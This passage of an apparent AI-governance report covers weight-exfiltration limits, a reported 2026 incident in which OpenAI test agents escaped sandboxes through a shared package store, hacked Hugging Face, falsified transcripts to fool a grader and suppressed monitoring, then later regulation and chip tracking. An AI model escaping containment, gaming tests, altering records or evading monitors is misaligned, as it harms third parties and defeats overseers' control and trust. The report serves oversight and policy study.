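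The limit must be high enough for legitimate traffic. If a group of chips running a chatbot needs up to one gigabit per second, as in Cankaya's estimate, a terabyte could leave in 2.2 hours. A developer can set a much stricter limit for machines that store weights without serving customers. In its full report on the safeguards, Anthropic called its controls preliminary and said it expected to reach sufficiently low limits over time. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Introducing the controls had also helped by forcing the company to find out where its data were going.

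The limit protects very little besides large files. A password, a customer's records or the code for a new training method may take up a few megabytes, which leave within seconds at 1 MB/s. The weights of a small model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about four and a half hours. The limit also does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect against criminals, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights, but not against nation-state attackers or insiders with that access.

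Nor does a limit on outgoing volume stop an agent from attacking someone else's computers, because the commands it has to send are short.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their sandboxes during a test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was using the test, called ExploitGym, to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

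OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" when it disclosed the break-in on 21 July. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal store, which fetched them from outside. According to its August technical report, OpenAI designed its network controls to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic and connections to forbidden destinations, and to let it see which model had done what.

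OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same package store. Some discovered they could leave messages there, and a previously unknown flaw in the store's software gave them a way to reach the internet. The weak point was a permitted service that OpenAI had provided partly to reduce the agents' contact with the outside world.

The test gave the agents a motive to look for a way around it. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

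### When the monitoring noticed

OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several warnings before the break-in:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.
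- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had made the store unavailable, staff found that someone had taken control of it with an administrator's powers. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about, and let the tests resume on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, when a tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package store. A separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure had triggered the alert. That attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but the alert led OpenAI to the break-in six days after it had ended.

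Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion on its own side and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 20 July the two companies compared records and linked the intrusion to OpenAI, sooner than either could have done from its own records alone. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

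The main problem in May and June was that staff saw the signs but did not grasp what they meant, and more sensors would not have fixed that. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' communication by early July. Hugging Face seems to have been slow to respond too. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists, among other improvements, an alert system that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

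The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws fairly conventional lessons from the case, such as isolating anything that runs code and watching the credentials and identities that machines use. The 19 July alert supports the second, since it came from monitoring accounts.

### What the records showed afterwards

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

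Their two main sources were a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

In July OpenAI had said that the models carried out the attack to obtain the test's solutions. From the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring program into passing them on impossible tasks. A log of connections would fit both explanations, but the researchers could favor one because the transcripts showed the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

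Many transcripts also lacked short stretches of activity, often because a sandbox had been reset. The researchers estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Agents had falsified the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the scoring program, not at human investigators. The researchers looked for subtler changes and found none, but they may have missed some.

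OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless OpenAI is referring to different records. In such a case, investigators could compare the transcripts with a separate log of network connections, stored where no agent could reach it.

A further problem is that the researchers had to rely on AI agents to read the transcripts, since no human could read 1,300 of them in six days when many were millions of tokens long. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were supposed to examine. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them but aren't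 confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It agreed with the researchers on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and it could redact non-public information from their report. The researchers say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They praise OpenAI's openness, and it invited them back twice with more data. But their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, so the account of when its monitoring detected the agents comes from OpenAI alone.

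Later disclosures showed that the case involved more than Hugging Face. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions during the intrusion and used four accounts on four other public services.

### Watching the reasoning as well as the traffic

OpenAI has since rebuilt its network controls. Research systems may connect only to a short list of approved destinations. The riskiest work is allowed no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Two independent layers enforce these rules, so that a flaw in one does not by itself let a system make unapproved connections. The controls also check approved connections for unusual volumes of data.

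The company is also expanding its use of software that searches agents' written reasoning for signs of deception or attempts to get around security. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI built the system after learning what to look for, and an alert would have helped only if staff had taken it more seriously than the one in June.

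In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. This is a reason to monitor models' written reasoning too, for as long as it includes their plans.

The monitoring system also needs protection from the agents. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

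### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026, demanded documents from OpenAI on 30 September, and sued the company on 16 November. The complaint accuses OpenAI of developing and testing its technology without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

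According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had told the public about only 27. If both figures count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of them.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its law against public nuisances. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently,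 but the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more.

OpenAI replied that the case singles it out for a problem that affects "every major AI lab", as quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also pointed to its published reports and its stronger safeguards. The claim that other labs share the problem has some support, since Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude model got out of a test and attacked three organisations. But that claim doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI reported too few incidents.

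The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a coalition of 15 states that wants OpenAI to account for the breach.

### The European enquiries

In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

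Formal investigations could follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The EU's AI Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during internal tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers such tests, the AI Office will have little power over the stage when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

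### Duties to keep and disclose logs

None of the main laws specifies which of its agents' connections a frontier developer must log during internal tests. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and document and report serious incidents. A developer could hardly do this without monitoring its networks, but the Act does not prescribe a method. Its detailed rules on automatic logs apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

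The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, commits signatories to keeping their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. This covers what a company wrote about an incident, but not the raw logs an outsider would need to check that account.

California also has a law on frontier developers, SB 53, which Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes as the first of its kind in the United States. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require an outside audit.

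Companies' own commitments are more detailed. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard called for monitoring, outside audits of the security programme and "any necessary retention of logs". The word "necessary" meant that Anthropic could decide how long to keep the logs, and it could also revise the standard. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. This would reduce dependence on what a company chooses to disclose, provided the researchers could also choose their own questions.

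A duty to keep logs would be useful only if it covered a fairly long period. OpenAI's agents posted their first message on the board on 12 May. METR and Redwood agreed to investigate on 29 July, 78 days later, and California served its demand for documents 141 days after the first message. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none from mid-May to show the researchers, and one that deleted them after 90 days would have had none from that time to give the state.

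## Finding hardware that nobody declared

An inspector who checks every server at the declared sites still learns nothing about undeclared ones. Random sampling has the same limit, because the samples come from the list of declared sites. Searching for undeclared data centres is subgoal 2B, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to become unworkable first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

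### Sales, customs and bank records

If officials know how many chips exist, the simplest method is to subtract the number that owners have declared, which leaves the number still to be found. Of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's estimate, about 4.5 million have no clearly identified owner. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the 4.5 million and leave about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

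Even the figures for identified owners are partly guesswork. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result to fit their reported capital spending. Subtracting such rough figures from the total can't reveal a small collection, since 10,000 chips are only 0.05% of the total. A government with the sellers' serial numbers could do much better.

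Customs data show where chips cross borders. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge of imports into a region that has too few declared sites to use them, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database that combines customs and production data to estimate how many AI chips each country has. Customs records alone miss chips that a country makes for itself, and a few hundred chips hardly change a national total. They also can't show whether anyone has installed the chips. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to the blogger Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*

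Banks can flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, and loan and lease documents sometimes list the machines. Crawford cites a Reuters report on Chinese financing records that list up to 764 AI servers and computing modules, many of them at a complex in Shanghai. The records do not identify the processors inside, so they give investigators a lead but don't prove that anyone broke export rules.

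### Satellite images

Three features, seen together, distinguish a large AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful of these, but it looks less distinctive as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
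| 10,000 H100s | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 H100s | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | about 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. An array of cooling towers on a building that small stands out, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

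The 10 MW limit comes from a single test, in which Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods. However, nobody was trying to hide the sites in the test. If a state tries hard to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

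### What outsiders learned about Horinger and Colossus 2

Epoch AI's map of data centres shows how much outsiders can infer about large sites from public evidence. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The 90% range is 30% to 79%, because the world total is uncertain too. The older count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite matched only 15% of chips to specific facilities.

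To measure a site, the analysts count the cooling units and the fans on each, estimate how much heat they can remove, and convert that into electrical power for the computing equipment. They then infer the number of chips from that power and the types of chip the owner was probably installing at the time.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this method to a campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. It estimates that the site had 170 MW of computing equipment in August 2026, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The analysts judged a building to be operating when coloured streaks in the images showed its fans turning. They also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. Images can't show how full the racks are, so the analysts used a reported average of about 76% for the whole district.

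Epoch AI notes that the estimate for Colossus 2 is firmer than most because the owner has disclosed the types and numbers of its chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger at roughly 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Dividing Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents by the 1.475 million estimated for Colossus 2 gives about 5.5%. The difference hardly matters, given the usual error in such estimates.

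That error can be large. Equipment specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate, but Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. For Horinger, a factor of 1.4 gives a range of about 120 to 240 MW. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much bigger errors. The analysts first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and that figure was unrealistic for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

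Satellite images are better for finding a large site than for checking its inventory, because an uncertainty of tens of megawatts in estimated power can amount to tens of thousands of chips. Inspectors would have to count the chips on site. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also compare the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

The map is also a weak test of whether anyone could find a secret site. Epoch AI mostly starts from news reports and company announcements, and work at Horinger began after an official ceremony. Its analysts have also found some sites themselves. While searching for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, for example, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres, but those companies weren't hiding them. Epoch AI also says that it is more likely to miss sites below 100 MW, and that the many sites of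 this size could together hold a significant share of AI compute.

### Electricity records

With access to electricity meters, a searcher can find much smaller collections of chips than satellites can reveal. Parshall studied groups of 16 H100s, the largest that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 American homes, which would stand out on a household meter.

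About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use at least 25 kW on average, so using that much power is little evidence that a building contains undeclared chips. The pattern of use over time is more informative. A typical business closes at night, so its average power use is about half its peak, whereas chips in a training run work around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings that used more than 50 kW on average, only six had an average above 90% of their peak in a typical month, few enough for inspectors to visit easily.

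Utilities have carried out searches at this scale. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that each site used 20–40 kW. The utility BC Hydro used about 9,000 devices to compare the power flowing into parts of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. The comparison worked because the meters didn't record the stolen power. They would record a paying customer's power, so the utility would have to rely on the pattern of use instead.

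Neither method picks out chips that share a meter with a much larger user, such as a factory. Inspectors would have to visit, and Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask 16 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years would need about 130 such groups, and finding any one of them would expose it. The chance that *n* random visits miss them all is

**(1 − 130 ÷ 235,000)ⁿ**

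This falls to 5% after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. The US workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so 2,700 is feasible. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 13 groups, and catching it with the same probability would take roughly 24,000 visits a year.

All of this assumes that inspectors recognise the chips whenever they are present, that the chips draw power from the grid, and that the searcher can trust the utility's data. Because of the last assumption, the method is mainly useful to governments searching their own territory. A rival state would need the other government's cooperation or spies of its own. Even a 10 MW load could belong to a smelter, a cryptocurrency mine or a large hospital campus.

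### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A hidden site still needs electricians, technicians and an internet connection. Parshall estimates that each group of 16 chips needs about one hands-on repair a year. Splitting a large project across many sites therefore tends to increase the number of people who know about it, though it also makes each site harder to detect.

Governments can pay whistleblowers to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money shared $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million. A state that breaks a treaty could stop its employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular face-to-face interviews with staff.

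Tips can in principle reveal a site of any size, but a small site employs fewer people who might talk, and nobody can calculate how likely they are to do so. A year without a tip is therefore weak evidence that no undeclared hardware exists.

Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages and human sources, but what they could find is mostly secret. Crawford cites a similar public case, in which the security firm Lava found 32 restricted Nvidia B300 chips through monitoring systems exposed on the internet, with addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that an internet address does not establish where a machine is. US export officials already combine intelligence with industry tips, trade data and companies' own admissions, according to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise.

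### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Export enforcement has produced the most detailed estimates of hardware in the wrong place. Tavenner refers to an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the closest published figure, a median of 466,000 chips with a 90% range from 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Many were newer and faster than the H100, so their combined capacity equaled that of about 660,000 H100s (290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be roughly a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025.

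Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or went missing, which total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100 equivalents.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's black market by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which brings the median estimate to about 700,000.

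Much of this second model comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI borrowed from this work, so the similarity between their results is only weak confirmation.

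Confirmed smuggling cases give only a minimum, because they leave out what investigators missed. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg. If half of it is hidden, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times the known amount. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted compute, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. On those assumptions, 100,000 confirmed chips could mean a total of 125,000 to a million.

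The sum of all allegations isn't a firm minimum, since some may be false. Epoch AI calls its figure of nearly 300,000 "neither a ceiling nor a floor". Almost 90% of it comes from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, and no court has yet found that either set of chips reached China. Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none.

These estimates also don't measure how much hardware a country would hide under a treaty. A smuggled chip may be in an ordinary Chinese data centre, which the government could choose to declare.

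### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should concentrate on following chips from the factory, for three reasons. First, states can probably hide data centres that are small but still large enough to matter for distributed training. A site with 5,000 H100s, for example, uses about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Second, chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement would regulate. In 2024 more than 80% of data-centre power went to computing other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large site would mostly find no AI chips and would sometimes have to enter sensitive government facilities. Third, fewer than 20 factories make the chips, which is a manageable number to monitor.

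The argument is strong for future production but hardly helps with the 20.2 million chips that already exist. For those, Scher and Thiergart would start with declarations and inspections, and they urge governments to begin tracking now. Delay makes untracked chips a bigger problem because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now, 10,000 untracked chips could do what would take 90,000 today, if they still worked.

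Chips from factories outside the agreement are a second gap. China's Huawei has its own designs and increasingly relies on Chinese factories. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Memory is the main constraint for now. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China can supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But even a small fraction of Nvidia's output is a large number of chips to leave untracked, so tracking works only if China takes part and opens its factories. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a *secret* factory for frontier chips infeasible today, because it would be too large and complex.

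Having few factories doesn't guarantee control over where their products go. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei relied through 2024 and 2025 on a stockpile of chips made by TSMC, the supply chain's tightest bottleneck. Monitors at the factory would also have to identify the real customer.

Tracking chips has the clearest advantage over satellites when the collections are small and scattered, because a registry can follow one chip as well as 10,000. If 500 chips disappear during transport, the registry shows that they are missing, whereas a satellite would probably never find them. But the registry doesn't show where they went, and Scher and Thiergart accept that verifiers should also monitor data centres.

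They may be too pessimistic about using electricity consumption to find those chips. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand sites in the United States use enough power to hide even 2,048 H100s, which draw 3.3 MW. A government could inspect all such sites on its own territory within a few years, but it would need permission to inspect those in a rival's country.

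## What hardware and traffic say about how dangerous an AI is

If all of these checks worked perfectly, a regulator would know where every chip was, who used it, how much it computed and how much data it exchanged. The regulator would still need a way to estimate risk from those measurements. The usual method is a *compute threshold*, a set number of operations above which the law treats a model as potentially dangerous and gives its developer extra duties.

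### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, current to July 2026, still has this figure. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, then evaluate the model and meet the duties on risk, security and incident reports described above. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them.

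The United States used a threshold ten times as high. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a Biden-era executive order, since withdrawn, required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both thresholds were meant to help officials decide which models to examine, and neither banned anything.

At 40% utilisation, the 10,000-chip site in the example above would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 50 times that much compute.

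### Why regulators count training compute

A developer can calculate the total before training starts. Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about four more:

**training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens**

Training the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 takes about 2.4 × 10¹² operations per token, so it passes the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations after roughly 4.1 trillion tokens. Meta's full pre-training run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Officials can check such a figure against an estimate based on the number of chips, their speed and the running time. In 23 comparisons, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which matters little for thresholds set in powers of ten.

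They think developers usually know a few weeks before the main training run that it will cross the threshold. Tests of the model itself come much later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained or even released. It adds that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold doesn't affect anyone else.

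Capability has also risen with compute. Among 231 language models that Erben and colleagues discuss, those with larger training runs were better at predicting the next token, the task that pre-training teaches. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows the compute behind frontier language models growing fivefold a year while the best score on Epoch's capability index rises by 14 points a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

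Ho and colleagues built their scale without any data on compute, so the steady rise is not an artefact of their method. The rise is consistent with each fivefold increase in compute producing about the same improvement. But algorithms and data improved over the same years, so we can't tell from the two trends alone how much of the gain came from compute.

Erben and colleagues report that compute helps predict a model's average score over many tasks but does not reliably predict its score on any one task. This is a problem for regulators because the danger often comes from one skill, such as finding security flaws.

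### Better algorithms

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. Better algorithms undermine the second condition because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

Researchers disagree about how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that it halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a newer estimate by Ho and colleagues of about 6. The highest of these estimates is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which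 looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. It gets a weighted average of 60, using weights the analyst chose by judgement, and a median of 16.

The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how long a threshold lasts. If a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, it will take only 10²⁵ after:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
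|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 28 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Comparing the cheapest model at each level includes any help that later developers got from earlier models, for example by training on their outputs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that small developers get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. It attributes 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs, so a run far below the threshold would gain less from them. This result relies on extrapolation and stops at 2023, so it leaves out the newer methods for training models to reason.

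A fixed threshold can therefore be too low for some models and too high for others. Frontier compute keeps growing, so more models pass 10²⁵ each year, including some that are no longer remarkable. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Models below the threshold are also reaching abilities that once took far more compute.

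Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That makes sense if the aim is to detect new abilities early. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability would instead have to keep lowering the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary but leaves open which aim should come first.

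### Ability that the training total leaves out

A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called *distillation*. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a small model with 1.3 billion weights was trained on mathematics exercises generated by another model. This training used about 2% of the small model's original training compute and raised its score on a standard test from 45% to 68%. Earlier models had needed around 34 billion weights to reach 80%. The small models did not gain the same flexibility in other subjects, but work from 2025 suggests that reasoning improves across a wider range of tests in models with about 1.6 billion weights or more.

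Distillation also makes it hard to decide how much compute to attribute to a model. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP writes exercises for a student model trained with 10²⁴, regulators could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, add only the compute used to write the exercises, or add neither. Erben and colleagues would leave out exercises that other developers could reuse, because nobody can consistently assign the compute behind them to one model. The student's total would then be 10²⁴ FLOP, even though some of its ability came from a training run 500 times as large.

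Later training also adds ability with little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. For a model at the EU threshold, that is less than 10²³ FLOP, or about seven hours of computing at the 10,000-chip site. The share is growing at some companies. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training, mainly to improve reasoning.

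Models can also do better by computing for longer on each answer, for example by working through more steps or producing several answers and choosing the best. This computing, called inference, happens after training, so it doesn't change the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none attaches a duty to inference. Long computations are becoming more affordable. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 study found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, partly because of cheaper hardware.

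Erben and colleagues would count such computation only when it feeds back into training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. For each move in its practice games, it used about 540 times as much computation to search for a good move as to learn from the result, so a total that left out the search would have missed nearly all the computation. But they consider computation by a model's later users outside the scope of rules for developers.

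Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run it without training anything. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a single good graphics card. Someone who downloads and runs the model does not cross a threshold, even if its original training did.

*Small models, big threats* (2026) estimated how much compute several campaigns that could harm society would need, and found that current limits allow that much. It made the same estimate for ordinary work, including spam filters, call-centre transcription and protein structure prediction. Limits low enough to block the harmful campaigns would also disrupt much of this ordinary work.

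### Two servers with the same traffic

Take two servers in the same building, each with eight identical chips. Both run the same downloaded model with 70 billion weights. A bank uses one to draft replies to its customers, and a fraud ring uses the other to draft messages that appear to come from the bank. Each server handles 40,000 requests an hour, and a request and its answer together average 2,000 tokens. Both servers therefore process 80 million tokens an hour, which gives:

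- **Traffic:** 80 million × 2 bytes = 160 megabytes an hour
- **Computation:** 2 × 70 billion × 80 million ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations an hour, about 39% of the chips' peak speed

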